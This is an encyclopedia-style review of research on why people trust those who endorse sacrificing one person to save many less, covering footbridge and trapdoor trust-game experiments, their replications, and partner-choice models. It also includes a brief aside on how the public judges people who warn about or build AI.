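# Distrust of decision-makers who reason in explicitly consequentialist terms

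## What the distrust is and how it is measured

People tend to trust someone less when that person says it is right to harm one individual to save several. Psychologists measure this distrust by showing participants a stranger's answer to a moral problem, then asking what they think of the stranger or how much money they would entrust to the stranger. The trust penalty is how much less people trust a stranger who endorses the harm than one who rejects it.

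Many of these experiments use the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Amy is standing on a footbridge over the tracks, next to a very large man. If she pushes him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley. Nothing else can save the five. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) showed each participant one of two answers, supposedly from another person who had read the same story. One answer was that Amy should push, because "it is better to save many lives than just one". The other was that she should not, because "killing people is just wrong", even if it has good consequences.

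Stories like this, in which harming one person is the only way to save several, are called sacrificial dilemmas. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. On the facts given in the story, it implies that the man should be pushed. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, counts everyone's welfare equally. A non-consequentialist (or "deontologist") holds that an act can be wrong, or can break a binding duty, even when it would bring better results. Non-consequentialists can still care a great deal about results. The stranger who opposes pushing the man accepts that it would save more lives.

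In these experiments, a "consequentialist" is usually just someone who chose to save more lives in one particular story, which doesn't show that they reason that way in general. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) found that about seven in ten participants approve of throwing a switch that sends a trolley down a side track, where it kills one worker instead of five. About the same share of those who read the footbridge case reject pushing a man off the bridge to save five, so many people evidently count lives in the first case but refuse to in the second.

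### Ratings and the trust game

The simplest way to measure distrust is to ask participants to rate a stranger from 1 to 7 on qualities such as morality, trustworthiness and warmth. But these ratings have no financial consequences for participants, and someone who has just compared two strangers' views on killing may guess what the experimenter expects. Everett and colleagues raised this worry about their own first experiments, in which each participant judged both strangers. They later showed each participant only one stranger and put real money at stake.

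Researchers measured this distrust with the trust game. In the 2018 version, the participant starts with 30 cents and may send none, some or all of it to a stranger. The experimenter doubles the amount sent, and the stranger then decides how much, if any, to return.

If the participant sends all 30 cents, the stranger receives 60. If the stranger then returns 40, the participant finishes with 40 cents, ten more than at the start, and the stranger keeps 20. If the stranger returns nothing, the participant finishes with nothing and the stranger keeps all 60. In general, a sender who starts with *X* and sends *s* ends up with *X* − *s* + *qKs*, where *K* is the multiplier and *q* is the share of the multiplied money that the stranger returns. The sender gains only if *qK* is greater than 1, so when the experimenter doubles the money, the stranger has to return more than half.

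A receiver who cared only about money would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing, but real players send and return a good deal more. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) sums up the idea of trust behind the game as "You put yourself in somebody else's hands." Unlike someone filling in a rating scale, the sender gives up something real, cannot compel a return, and in these experiments has little to go on except the stranger's moral answer. Ratings and transfers can also give different results. In one of the 2016 experiments, participants sent more money to one stranger than to the other, though their ratings of the two strangers' trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

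However, the amount sent does not measure trust alone. Because the money grows on the way, a generous sender may intend part of it as a gift. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by the economist James Cox, with tripled transfers, in which senders gave $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 when the receiver could not return anything. People may also mind being betrayed more than losing the same bet to chance, although experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

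Neither complication would create a trust penalty by itself. Each participant reads a randomly assigned answer, so the two groups of senders should be about equally generous and equally wary of betrayal. But dislike could create a penalty. A participant may not want to give money to someone who would push a man off a bridge, whatever return the participant expects. The researchers also ask senders to predict what share will come back, which helps to distinguish dislike from doubt about repayment.

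The stakes are also tiny. Participants in the 2018 trust game earned $1.80 for taking part and could add at most 60 cents by playing, and how someone risks 30 cents may be a poor guide to how they would risk their savings. The game also can't replace an opinion poll. Survey respondents are usually asked whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one "can't be too careful", and Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report mixed evidence on whether the answers predict how much people send.

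To compare results across ratings and cents, researchers convert them to an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. One of the 2018 experiments combined the footbridge case with a similar story about testing a vaccine. The stranger who refused the sacrifice scored 5.55 for morality and the one who favoured it scored 4.37. The standard deviations were a little over 1, so *d* was 1.04. The gap in the money sent was just under 3 cents, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 cents, so *d* was only 0.23. If scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.04 would put the average member of the higher group above about 85% of the lower group. A *d* of 0.23 would put that person above about 59%, compared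 with 50% if there were no difference.

### Verdict, reason, procedure and standard

A stranger who says "push, because it is better to save many lives than just one" has given a verdict and a reason for it. Participants may also guess how the stranger makes decisions in general and what the stranger thinks makes an act right. A person's verdict, reason, decision procedure and standard of rightness need not match.

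Most of the experiments don't separate a person's verdict from the reason given for it. They pair willingness to sacrifice someone with a count of lives, and refusal with a rule against killing, so the penalty they measure could be a response to the verdict, the reason or both. Somebody could instead refuse to push a person in front of a trolley on wholly consequentialist grounds, thinking that everyone would live in fear if bystanders felt free to do so. Somebody else could approve of a killing out of respect for what the victim wants. The experiments' wording also differs in what each stranger acknowledges. The one who refuses to push mentions the people who will die as a result, while the one who favours pushing doesn't mention the man who will be killed, and part of the penalty may be for leaving him out.

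In one of their 2016 experiments, Everett and colleagues varied the reason separately from the verdict. A soldier is caught in a trap, the enemy will torture him to death, and his commander offers to kill him quickly once he is unconscious. Some participants read that the soldier begged for this, others that he begged not to die. They then met a stranger who justified a verdict by the reduction of overall suffering, the wrongness of killing, or the commander's duty to respect the soldier's wishes. Among strangers whose verdict matched the soldier's plea, the reason made no statistically significant difference to ratings or to money, although the difference in morality ratings came close to significance. This was also a single experiment on an unusual story. Where the verdict went against the plea, participants thought better of the stranger who refused to kill than of the one who wanted to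 reduce suffering, but those two strangers differed in both verdict and reason, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reason.

The distinction between a decision procedure and a standard of rightness comes from philosophy. Critics of act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, had objected that nobody could live by it because emergencies leave no time to work out the consequences. They also argued that a person would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend on that decision, without end. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that objections based on the difficulty of applying the theory fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

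According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, most consequentialists, from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill onward, have put forward their principle as a standard, not as a method to use before every choice. The entry illustrates the distinction with golf and investing. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, the test of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund instead of trying to pick winners. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

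Railton (1984), defending consequentialism against the charge that it estranges people from those they love, distinguished subjective from objective consequentialism. Under subjective consequentialism, a person should work out at every choice which available act would do the most good, and then try to do it. Under objective consequentialism, the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person chose it. A "sophisticated" consequentialist is committed to the objective standard and uses whatever ways of deciding serve it best, which may mean seldom calculating.

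Railton gives the example of Juan, whose work keeps him apart from his wife Linda every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to see her, though he knows the fare might do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. If it would, Juan has done the wrong thing by the objective standard. A consequentialist can still approve of the character that led him to visit Linda, because people with settled loyalties may act rightly more often than people who reconsider their loyalties each time.

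Someone who gives the consequentialist answer to the footbridge dilemma will not necessarily calculate the consequences of keeping each promise, though a participant who hears that answer may conclude that they will. Juan, the husband in Railton's example, does not. It is harder to say whether people should find Juan reassuring. In Railton's account, he would seek a different sort of life if he stopped believing that his own was morally defensible, so his loyalty is conditional even if he rarely thinks about the condition. Railton answers that this need not damage the marriage, but someone choosing a business partner with no shared history to rely on might reasonably want more than conditional loyalty.

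### Trust in what?

*Trust* is a loose word. *The determinants of trust*, a study of people in six OECD countries, quotes a definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has "positive expectations of the intentions or behaviour of another". Those expectations can concern different things. A patient may be sure that a surgeon operates well (competence) but doubt that the surgeon would admit to a mistake (honesty) or put the patient's interests ahead of the hospital's (goodwill).

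The trust game mostly measures whether the sender expects goodwill from the receiver. Returning money takes no skill, and in the usual version the receiver makes no promises or factual claims. A low transfer is therefore weak evidence of whether the sender would believe what the receiver says or rely on their technical judgment.

Ratings can be more specific if researchers score each trait separately. In 2018, Everett and colleagues scored warmth, competence and loyalty separately, but they merged "moral" and "trustworthy" into a single morality score and had no question about honesty alone. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the gap in competence (*d* = 0.29) was much smaller than the gap in morality. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025), a study of how people treat someone who helps strangers and relatives alike, likewise combines a trust game with separate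 ratings of warmth and competence. All these measures record how trustworthy a person seems, not whether people who would push the man are in fact less reliable.

Observers rely on such impressions because they have little else to go on. The psychologist Molly Crockett, who co-authored the 2016 and 2018 experiments, told Daniel Kahneman in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, "I can't get inside your head", so people judge how far to trust someone from the judgments and decisions they can see.

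Outsiders cannot check most of what is said by people who warn about AI or build it. A warning may concern a catastrophe that has never happened, and a company may know things about its unreleased models that nobody else does. The public has to judge whether these speakers understand the technology, report honestly what they know, and would protect other people even if doing so set back their own plans. If a speaker justifies a danger to some people by its benefits to many, listeners may treat the argument as evidence about the speaker. The footbridge experiments are most relevant to how listeners judge a speaker's goodwill, and much less relevant to whether they would believe a technical claim.

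## Why people might avoid a partner who weighs every case

Researchers looked for the trust penalty because the evolutionary theory of partner choice led them to expect it. According to this theory, people compete to be picked for trade, hunting and other joint work. Those who reliably act for mutual benefit get picked more often, and those who contribute less than others gradually drop out of the exchange. Moral traits that help a person get picked therefore spread.

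People choosing a partner can't see motives, and a good record is limited evidence of loyalty, because someone who cooperates only when it benefits them has the same record as a loyal partner until the benefit ends. People therefore look for other clues, and Everett and colleagues argued in 2016 that moral judgments provide them. A person who says stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than one who says it depends on the results. Refusing to harm someone also suggests empathy and a horror of causing injury, which people value in a partner. If such impressions help attract partners, quickly refusing to harm people could have become the usual human reaction, even where it leads to worse results.

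These clues can conflict, since one person may follow rules coldly while another is horrified at the thought of pushing the man and still thinks it right. The footbridge experiments also test only the observer's side of the theory. They can show that people prefer a stranger who refuses to push, but not that this preference shaped how moral intuitions evolved.

A more practical difficulty is that people can state a moral opinion without giving anything up. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people divide money with someone who had no say, and then play a trust game. Some knew from the start that their first choice might matter later, and others did not. Generosity earned the most trust when the giver had not known it might matter and could not lie about it afterwards. People who had been ungenerous lied about it when they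 could, and then proved untrustworthy in the trust game. A stranger's answer to the footbridge case is more like an unverified claim than a verified gift. But participants judging that stranger had little reason to suspect that the answer was tailored to them, whereas an audience may well suspect this of a speaker who announces a principle to win it over.

### Cooperating without looking

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) worked out mathematically when it makes sense to drop a partner for calculating. They start from the everyday observation that a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has.

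Their model is a game between two players, here called Nora and Paul, who may deal with each other over many rounds. In each round, Nora could gain a random amount by letting Paul down, and the amount is hidden in an envelope. This temptation is low with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and high with probability 1 − *p*. Nora can open the envelope or leave it shut, and then she cooperates or defects. Paul sees whether she looked and what she did. He then ends or continues the relationship. If he continues it, there is another round with probability *w*.

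When Nora cooperates, she earns *a* and Paul earns *b*, both positive. When she defects, she earns *c*ₗ if the temptation is low and *c*ₕ if it is high, where *a* < *c*ₗ < *c*ₕ, and Paul receives *d*, which is negative. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0, so Paul would do better with no partner than with one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

They then look for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In one equilibrium Nora never looks and always cooperates, and Paul leaves if she looks. It exists when

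*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

The left side is what a lasting relationship is worth to Nora, and the right side is the average temptation. If Paul doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, she will always cooperate only if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ.

The relationship now has to be worth more to Nora than the largest temptation, because she can wait for that temptation and take it. If the relationship is worth less than that but still meets the earlier condition, cooperation can last only if she doesn't look.

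Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *w* is 0.8, so an unbroken relationship lasts five rounds on average and is worth 5 to each of them. The temptation is 2 in 90% of rounds and 20 in the other 10%, and Paul loses 20 if he is betrayed. The average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, which is less than the relationship is worth, but the high temptation of 20 is far more.

If Paul tolerates Nora's looking, her best plan is to open every envelope, cooperate while the temptation is low and defect when the 20 turns up. She can then expect about 10.4 in total, while Paul can expect to lose about 3.9. Suppose she opens the first envelope, finds a 2 and cooperates. Paul has earned 1, but he should still leave, because he would lose about 3.1 on average by staying, even allowing for the chance that there is no further round. If Nora knows that he will leave, she does best to keep the envelope shut,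 which brings her 5. If she opens it, she can expect at most 3.8, by defecting at once.

The result depends on the size of the temptation. If the high temptation were 4 instead of 20, Nora would never have a reason to give up a relationship worth 5, and Paul could let her look as often as she liked. Hoffman and colleagues make the same point about a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose a valuable partnership by doing so. On their account, people should mind calculation mainly when large temptations arise occasionally and betrayal would do serious damage.

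Players in the model don't need to work any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies became more common. For each of 50 values of *a*, they started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, while others ended with no cooperation, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. The researchers suggest that real people avoid looking because it feels wrong.

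The model requires looking to be visible. If Nora could peek in secret, Paul would learn nothing from a shut envelope. Hoffman and colleagues reply that people often reveal that they have looked by hesitating or by the questions they ask. That is plausible for a colleague asking about page counts, but less so for someone who has had a week to prepare a statement. The model's game also repeats, while a participant in a trust game usually meets the stranger once. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015) covers single encounters with a version in which the second player decides whether to leave before the first chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperation without looking can emerge in that version too.

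### Weighing costs to other people

Unlike Nora, whose envelope contains a gain for herself, the stranger who would push the man off the footbridge gains nothing. Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that people want politicians to consider the likely deaths before invading a country, and object only when politicians consider the effect on votes. By that reasoning, people should welcome it when a consequentialist weighs other people's lives.

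Hoffman and colleagues connect the two cases through Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. They suggest that someone who uses others in this way is liable to mistreat a partner when it becomes expedient. This is an assumption about psychology that doesn't follow from the equations.

The model can also be extended to a sincere utilitarian. Suppose the envelope shows how much good Nora could do for strangers by letting Paul down. She would count his loss of 20 as well, so she would betray him less readily than a selfish partner would. But she would still betray him if the benefit to others were large enough, and he could not tell when that would be.

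Philosophers had argued over a similar problem much earlier. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson imagined a society in which everyone is a rational act-utilitarian and knows that the others are too. If Nora promises to meet Paul on Tuesday, Paul knows that she will come only if coming has the best results. Her promise could give her a reason to come by leading him to expect her, since he would then be let down if she stayed away. But he has no reason to expect her unless the promise has already given her a reason to come. This reasoning is circular, so the promise adds no assurance. Hodgson made a similar argument about truth-telling and concluded that act-utilitarianism could defeat its own purpose if everyone followed it.

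Peter Singer replied in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972) that act-utilitarians would see how much everyone gains from being able to rely on one another's word, and would count helping to build and preserve that practice as a good consequence. A follower of Hodgson can still ask how the practice would get started, since the first promise would seem to support the practice only if somebody already had a reason to believe that promise.

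Hodgson's circle depends on everybody being an act-utilitarian. In ordinary life, Paul relies on promises out of habit and plans his Tuesday around the meeting. This gives Nora a good reason to turn up even if she is an act-utilitarian, and her reputation gives her another. The remaining objection is that she will break her word whenever doing so would bring even slightly better results overall, after counting his disappointment and the damage to trust. Most people who believe in keeping promises would also miss the meeting to save a life, but they would want a much stronger reason than a small net gain.

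### Do people punish calculation?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the envelope idea in the laboratory. In one experiment, people could find out exactly what helping would cost them before deciding whether to help. In another, the researchers recorded how long people considered the cost. In both, participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers also trusted the uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

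A central result of Jordan and colleagues' paper later failed to replicate. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments, including Jordan and colleagues', which was one of two picked at random. The original experiment had a sample of 735. The repeat used 1,826, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Holzmeister's team tested only one finding from each paper, so the failure applies to only one of Jordan and colleagues' findings.

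*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments, with about 13,000 people in Britain and predictions registered in advance. Participants read about a player who had entrusted 10 pence to someone and got nothing back. A helper, who also had 10 pence, could pay to compensate that player. The price was between nothing and the full 10 pence, and the helper could check it before deciding. An observer then played a trust game with the helper.

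When observers could not see whether helpers had checked the price, 78% of helpers checked, compared with 69% when observers could see. Helpers evidently expected checking to look bad. Observers reacted less strongly than this would suggest. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among participants who had answered almost all the comprehension questions correctly, the difference was nearly six percentage points and statistically significant. Helpers who had not checked also returned more of what they received (49% against 44%), which gave observers some reason to pay attention to checking.

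Engeler and Raihani also ran a version closer to consequentialist reasoning, in which helpers knew what helping would cost them but could check how much good it would do. Observers sent 63.1% to helpers who had not checked and 61.5% to those who had, a difference that was not significant. In a parallel experiment on punishing a cheat, observers sent slightly more to punishers who had first found out how much the punishment would hurt, but this difference was not significant either. So people lost little or no trust by looking into the consequences for others, at least where nobody had to be sacrificed. This suggests that the large gaps in the footbridge ratings come more from the willingness to kill, or from what people infer from it, than from the calculation itself.

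Martin Turpin and colleagues proposed that observers infer that someone who weighs every case is unpredictable. *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes their six studies, which involved 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Participants read about someone who could save five people by pushing one person onto train tracks or onto a bomb, and who either did so or did nothing. They rated how moral and how predictable this person was, and judged the harm, the intention and the justification. The Dani were unfamiliar with railways, so the researchers replaced the trolley with a falling tree for them. The interpreter did not know what the researchers expected to find.

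Participants in both groups saw the person who sacrificed one to save five as less predictable and less moral. This correlation could simply mean that people who dislike someone rate them badly on everything. Better evidence is that in cases where the sacrifice seemed more predictable, participants no longer thought the person who refused was more moral. Turpin suggested that people may worry about "some hypothetical offer" that would lead a calculating partner to betray them, much as Paul worries about the rare envelope with 20 in it.

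A strict consequentialist always picks whatever does the most good, but predicting that choice requires knowing the facts as the consequentialist sees them, and a partner seldom knows them that way. Someone who has ruled out killing altogether is much easier to predict. However, the person who refused to kill in the study also did nothing, so participants may simply find inaction easier to predict than action.

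### Rules or reliability

In the Edge conversation with Molly Crockett, Daniel Kahneman challenged the theory by asking whether people like those who take rule-based positions or those who are trustworthy. Crockett answered that people take condemning wrongdoing, and preferring "a hard-and-fast morality over one that's more flexible", as signs that someone is trustworthy.

If people prefer rule-keepers only because keeping rules is a sign of reliability, the preference should fade when they have better evidence of reliability. Someone who has run a shop with a utilitarian for twenty years should hardly care how she answers trolley problems. Turpin's results fit this, since the preference for the person who refused disappeared when the alternative looked predictable. But Hoffman and colleagues' account of gut feelings allows that people may have come to like rule-keepers because they were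 reliable, and may go on liking them even with better information, much as people go on liking sugar when they have plenty to eat. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by showing observers a long record of a consequentialist's honest dealing and measuring how much distrust remained.

The theory is also meant to explain why moral intuitions follow rules, but they may do so less than its proponents thought. For the meta-analysis *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), Fahrenwaldt and colleagues combined 731 results from 139 experimental studies of what drives moral judgments. Intuition favoured rule-based answers, but with an odds ratio of only 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If half of the people who reflected on a dilemma refused the sacrifice, about 54% of those relying on intuition would refuse it.

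Partner choice could still have shaped what people think after reflection, and most people do refuse to push the man. The small effect also does not count against the part of the theory about observers, since people may prefer partners who keep rules, however those partners arrived at them.

A similar doubt applies to cooperation. Hoffman and colleagues offered their model partly to explain why people who decide quickly cooperate more. The *Registered Replication Report* on a well-known 2012 experiment found that, among participants who kept to the time limits, those who had to hurry contributed about 10 percentage points more than those who had to wait. After including those who missed the limits, it concluded that the gap probably reflected who had managed to comply, and that time pressure itself had no effect. Fast deciders may still be more cooperative people, in which case speed would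 be a useful clue when choosing a partner, even though hurrying does not make people more generous.

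## Trust games with people who would sacrifice one to save many

If people choose partners based on the partners' moral judgments, they should be wary of entrusting money to a stranger who would push a man off a footbridge to save more people. Everett and colleagues tested this in a 2016 paper with nine experiments on Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

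In the first experiment, 195 participants read the footbridge case and then saw two strangers' answers, one for pushing the man and one against. They rated the stranger who refused as more moral (*d* = 1.10) and more trustworthy (*d* = 1.07). The second experiment added a trust game with imaginary money. Its 219 participants said they would send 63% of their 30 cents to the stranger who refused and 40% to the one who would push. They expected to get back 43% from the refuser and 24% from the other. When asked which stranger they would rather play with, 80% picked the refuser.

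In the third experiment, each of the 144 participants saw only one stranger, and this time the money was real. Participants sent 59% of their 30 cents if the stranger refused to push and 40% if the stranger would push (*d* = 0.46), or about 18 cents versus 12.

Participants in the paid game expected the stranger who refused to sacrifice one person to return 28%, and the other stranger 21%. Even if the experimenter tripled the money, a 28% return would be less than the sender gave up, so if participants meant their predictions, they expected to lose money on either stranger. Some of what they sent was probably a gift, and they may have sent the other stranger less partly out of dislike. Doubt about repayment seems to matter too. When the researchers later repeated the experiment with more people, the gap in predicted returns was about as large as the gap in money sent.

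### Trusting people who agree

Most participants thought it wrong to push the man, so the trust penalty could be an agreement effect, in which people tend to trust those who give the same moral answer they do.

Everett and colleagues tested whether agreement explained the results by looking separately at the participants who would push. If agreement explained everything, these participants should have favoured the stranger who would push too. In the first three experiments they showed no significant preference in ratings or money, and in the imaginary game they expected the refuser to return more. In that game, 35% of participants who thought pushing "not at all wrong" wanted the refuser as a partner, while only 6% of those who thought it "very wrong" wanted the stranger who would push. The researchers favour the explanation that people like both those who agree with them and those who refuse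 to sacrifice anyone. For participants who would push, these two preferences favour different strangers and roughly cancel out.

Only about 40 participants in the paid experiment would push, leaving around 20 for each stranger. With groups that small, a fairly strong preference in either direction could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Using a person as a means

Pushing someone off a bridge is a violent assault, and participants may simply not want to deal with a person who would attack a stranger. To test this, Everett and colleagues changed the story so that a bystander can use a switch to open a trapdoor under the large man. He still falls, and his body still stops the trolley.

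In this experiment, 101 participants saw both strangers' answers and played for imaginary money. They sent 67% to the stranger who refused and 56% to the one who would open the trapdoor (*d* = 0.30). The figures for the push had been 63% and 40%, so the gap was about half as wide without the push. Participants were also less opposed to the sacrifice itself, with 61% against it.

In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with real money. Each sender had 20 cents and could send all of it or none. They report that 69.2% sent it when the recipient refused to sacrifice one person to save many, and 57.7% when the recipient would make the sacrifice. These percentages are close to the earlier ones. However, their regression puts the gap at 21 percentage points instead of 11.5, and with 168 senders only the larger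 gap would be statistically significant. The result is in the same direction as the original, but the size of the effect is unclear.

Everett and colleagues attribute the penalty to people's dislike of using others as "mere means". In both the footbridge and the trapdoor cases, the five survive only if the man's body stops the trolley. In the switch case, the bystander turns the trolley onto a side track where one worker is standing, but the five would be just as safe if that track were empty.

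Under the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy, these cases differ because it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, which Hoffman and colleagues also drew on, supports a similar distinction. For partner choice, the idea is that people want partners who see others as having wishes and needs of their own, and someone willing to use a stranger's body as a brake does not seem to be that kind of partner.

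If this is right, the penalty should shrink or disappear in the switch case. It disappeared in a first test with 122 participants and imaginary money. They sent 59% to the stranger who would divert the trolley and 53% to the one who would not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers then ran their largest experiment, in which 740 people played for real money. Each participant read either the footbridge or the switch case and met one stranger. In the footbridge case, participants again sent more to strangers who refused to sacrifice one person (*d* = 0.31). The difference in the switch case was not significant (*d* = 0.13). When choosing a partner, 70% of participants preferred the refuser in the footbridge case, but in the switch case 64% preferred the stranger who would sacrifice one person. Capraro and colleagues also found no significant penalty in a pilot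 study of the switch case with 246 people.

These results are evidence against the idea that people just trust whoever agrees with them. In the switch case, 72% of participants favoured the sacrifice, close to the 70% who opposed it in the footbridge case. If agreement alone determined trust, strangers who would divert the trolley should have gained about as much as strangers who refused the sacrifice on the footbridge. Participants did prefer those who would divert the trolley as partners, but did not entrust them with significantly more money or rate them significantly higher.

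Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on whether the victim is used as a means, is that people generally like anyone who refuses to kill and also like those who agree with them. These two preferences would add up in the footbridge case, where most participants oppose the sacrifice, and cancel out in the switch case, where most favour it. But among participants who favoured the sacrifice, the two preferences should conflict in the same way in both cases. Instead, those who would push the man still rated the refuser as more moral (*d* = 0.55), while those who would divert the trolley rated the two strangers alike. So the kind of sacrifice probably matters in itself, although people who would push a man off a bridge are a minority and may differ from other participants in other ways.

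It is less clear that being used as a means is what matters. Everett and colleagues also discuss Baumard and Sheskin's fairness account, which holds that a person who is already safe is entitled to stay safe, whereas people who are all in danger have an equal claim to be saved. In the footbridge case, the man was safe until somebody dropped him. In the switch case, the workers were all on the tracks, and only chance had sent the trolley towards the five. The cases therefore differ both in whether the victim is used as a means and in whether the victim was already safe. To separate these two features, researchers would need a story in which a safe bystander dies as a side effect, for example because a diverted trolley runs off the rails and into a garden. None of the nine experiments included one.

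### The soldier who asks to be killed

Baumard and Sheskin's account is a form of contractualism, which bases morality on terms that people could fairly agree to. A contractualist may approve of a killing if the person killed wants it, while someone who believes killing is always wrong will not. Everett and colleagues used the story of the trapped soldier to test whether people would place more trust in the contractualist or in the person who rejects all killing.

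In the first version, the soldier begs his leader not to leave him behind for the enemy to torture to death. Each of 145 participants met one of two strangers. One thought it acceptable to kill someone "if it reduces their suffering", and the other said that killing people is just wrong. Participants sent 64% of their money to the stranger who approved of the killing and 51% to the one who opposed it (*d* = 0.33). They also expected a larger share back from the stranger who approved (37% against 28%).

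Participants' ratings of the two strangers did not match how they entrusted their money. They rated the stranger who refused to sacrifice one person as more moral (*d* = 0.47), and their ratings of the two strangers' trustworthiness did not differ significantly. They evidently thought someone could be more moral and still be a worse partner in the game.

This reversal is narrow because the killing in the story is for the soldier's own benefit, not anyone else's. Three quarters of participants also thought it was right. The experiment shows that people don't automatically distrust someone who approves of a killing, but it doesn't show whether they would trust someone who would sacrifice one unwilling person to save others.

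The first version also left unclear what participants were responding to. "Reduces their suffering" could express a duty to the soldier or a concern for good results, and his plea not to be left behind is not quite a request to die. To address both problems, the 454-person follow-up varied the soldier's plea and the strangers' reasons. When he asked to be killed, 88% of participants thought it right to kill him, compared with 44% when he asked to be spared.

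Participants rated strangers whose verdict respected the soldier's plea as more moral and more trustworthy, and sent them more money. They also expected these strangers to return more and chose them as partners more often, but these differences were not significant. Among those who respected the plea, the reason they gave made no significant difference.

This is the closest the 2016 experiments come to testing consequentialist reasoning separately from a consequentialist verdict, and it gives no sign that people withhold money because of the reasoning. Engeler and Raihani similarly found that helpers lost little or no trust by checking how much good their help would do. But the 2016 test was not very sensitive. Its six versions had about 76 participants each, and a comparison of two groups that size would detect a difference of *d* = 0.3 slightly less than half the time. The test could have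 missed a penalty for reasoning as large as the whole footbridge penalty in the 740-person experiment.

The design was also limited because the stranger who cared about overall suffering always approved of the killing, and the one who thought killing simply wrong always refused. No participant met someone who had added up the suffering and decided to spare the soldier. Still, the soldier experiment suggests that the verdict and whether the victim would accept it matter more than the reason behind the verdict.

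### Repeating the experiments

Within a year, Bostyn and Roets published an independent replication, *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas* (2017), and concluded that their studies "clearly confirmed the main finding". FORRT's atlas lists the replication as successful in its entry on the paper by Everett and colleagues.

According to Capraro and colleagues, that work used a trust game and a four-player public goods game, both with hypothetical payoffs. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, and everyone shares the proceeds, including those who put in nothing. Participants expected people who refused to sacrifice one person to save many to behave better in both games. Those people did behave better in the public goods game, but they were no more trustworthy than anyone else in the trust game.

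Sacco, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Adaptive Utility of Deontology*, studied how observers respond to a pattern of answers instead of a single one. They showed 133 students at an American university eight faces, each with answers to five dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find a group of hiding villagers. Four of the people pictured always accepted the sacrifice and four always rejected it. The students imagined that they would later work with each person on a joint task.

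On a scale from 1 to 7, the students gave people who always refused the sacrifices an average trust rating of 5.29, and those who always accepted them 2.83. This difference (*d* = 2.85) was well over twice the one in the 2016 ratings. The students also liked the refusers more, by 4.53 to 2.39. Whether the face was a man's or a woman's made no significant difference. Female students disliked those who accepted the sacrifices more than male students did, but only 29 of the students were men.

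You can probably learn more about a person from five matching answers than from one. But five matching answers also make a stranger look extreme, since many people accept some sacrifices and reject others. Every student saw both kinds of person, forty answers in all, and could easily have worked out what the study was about. Sacco and colleagues used no money, and they acknowledge that the ratings may not predict behaviour.

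Nearly all of this early evidence came from Western participants. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reports two experiments in China. In the first, 159 people played a trust game with a partner they knew nothing about. They then read another player's answer to the footbridge case and played again. They had 10 tokens in each round, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. They sent an average of 6.89 tokens to a partner who refused to push and 3.73 to one who would push.

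In the opening round, before participants read their partners' answers, the two groups sent almost the same amount, 5.79 and 5.94 tokens. After reading the answers, participants sent 1.1 more tokens to the partner who rejected the push and 2.2 fewer to the one who approved of it. About two thirds of the gap was therefore a penalty for approving of the push, and the rest was a reward for rejecting it. The American experiments had no comparable round with an unknown partner, so their gaps could also be part penalty and part reward.

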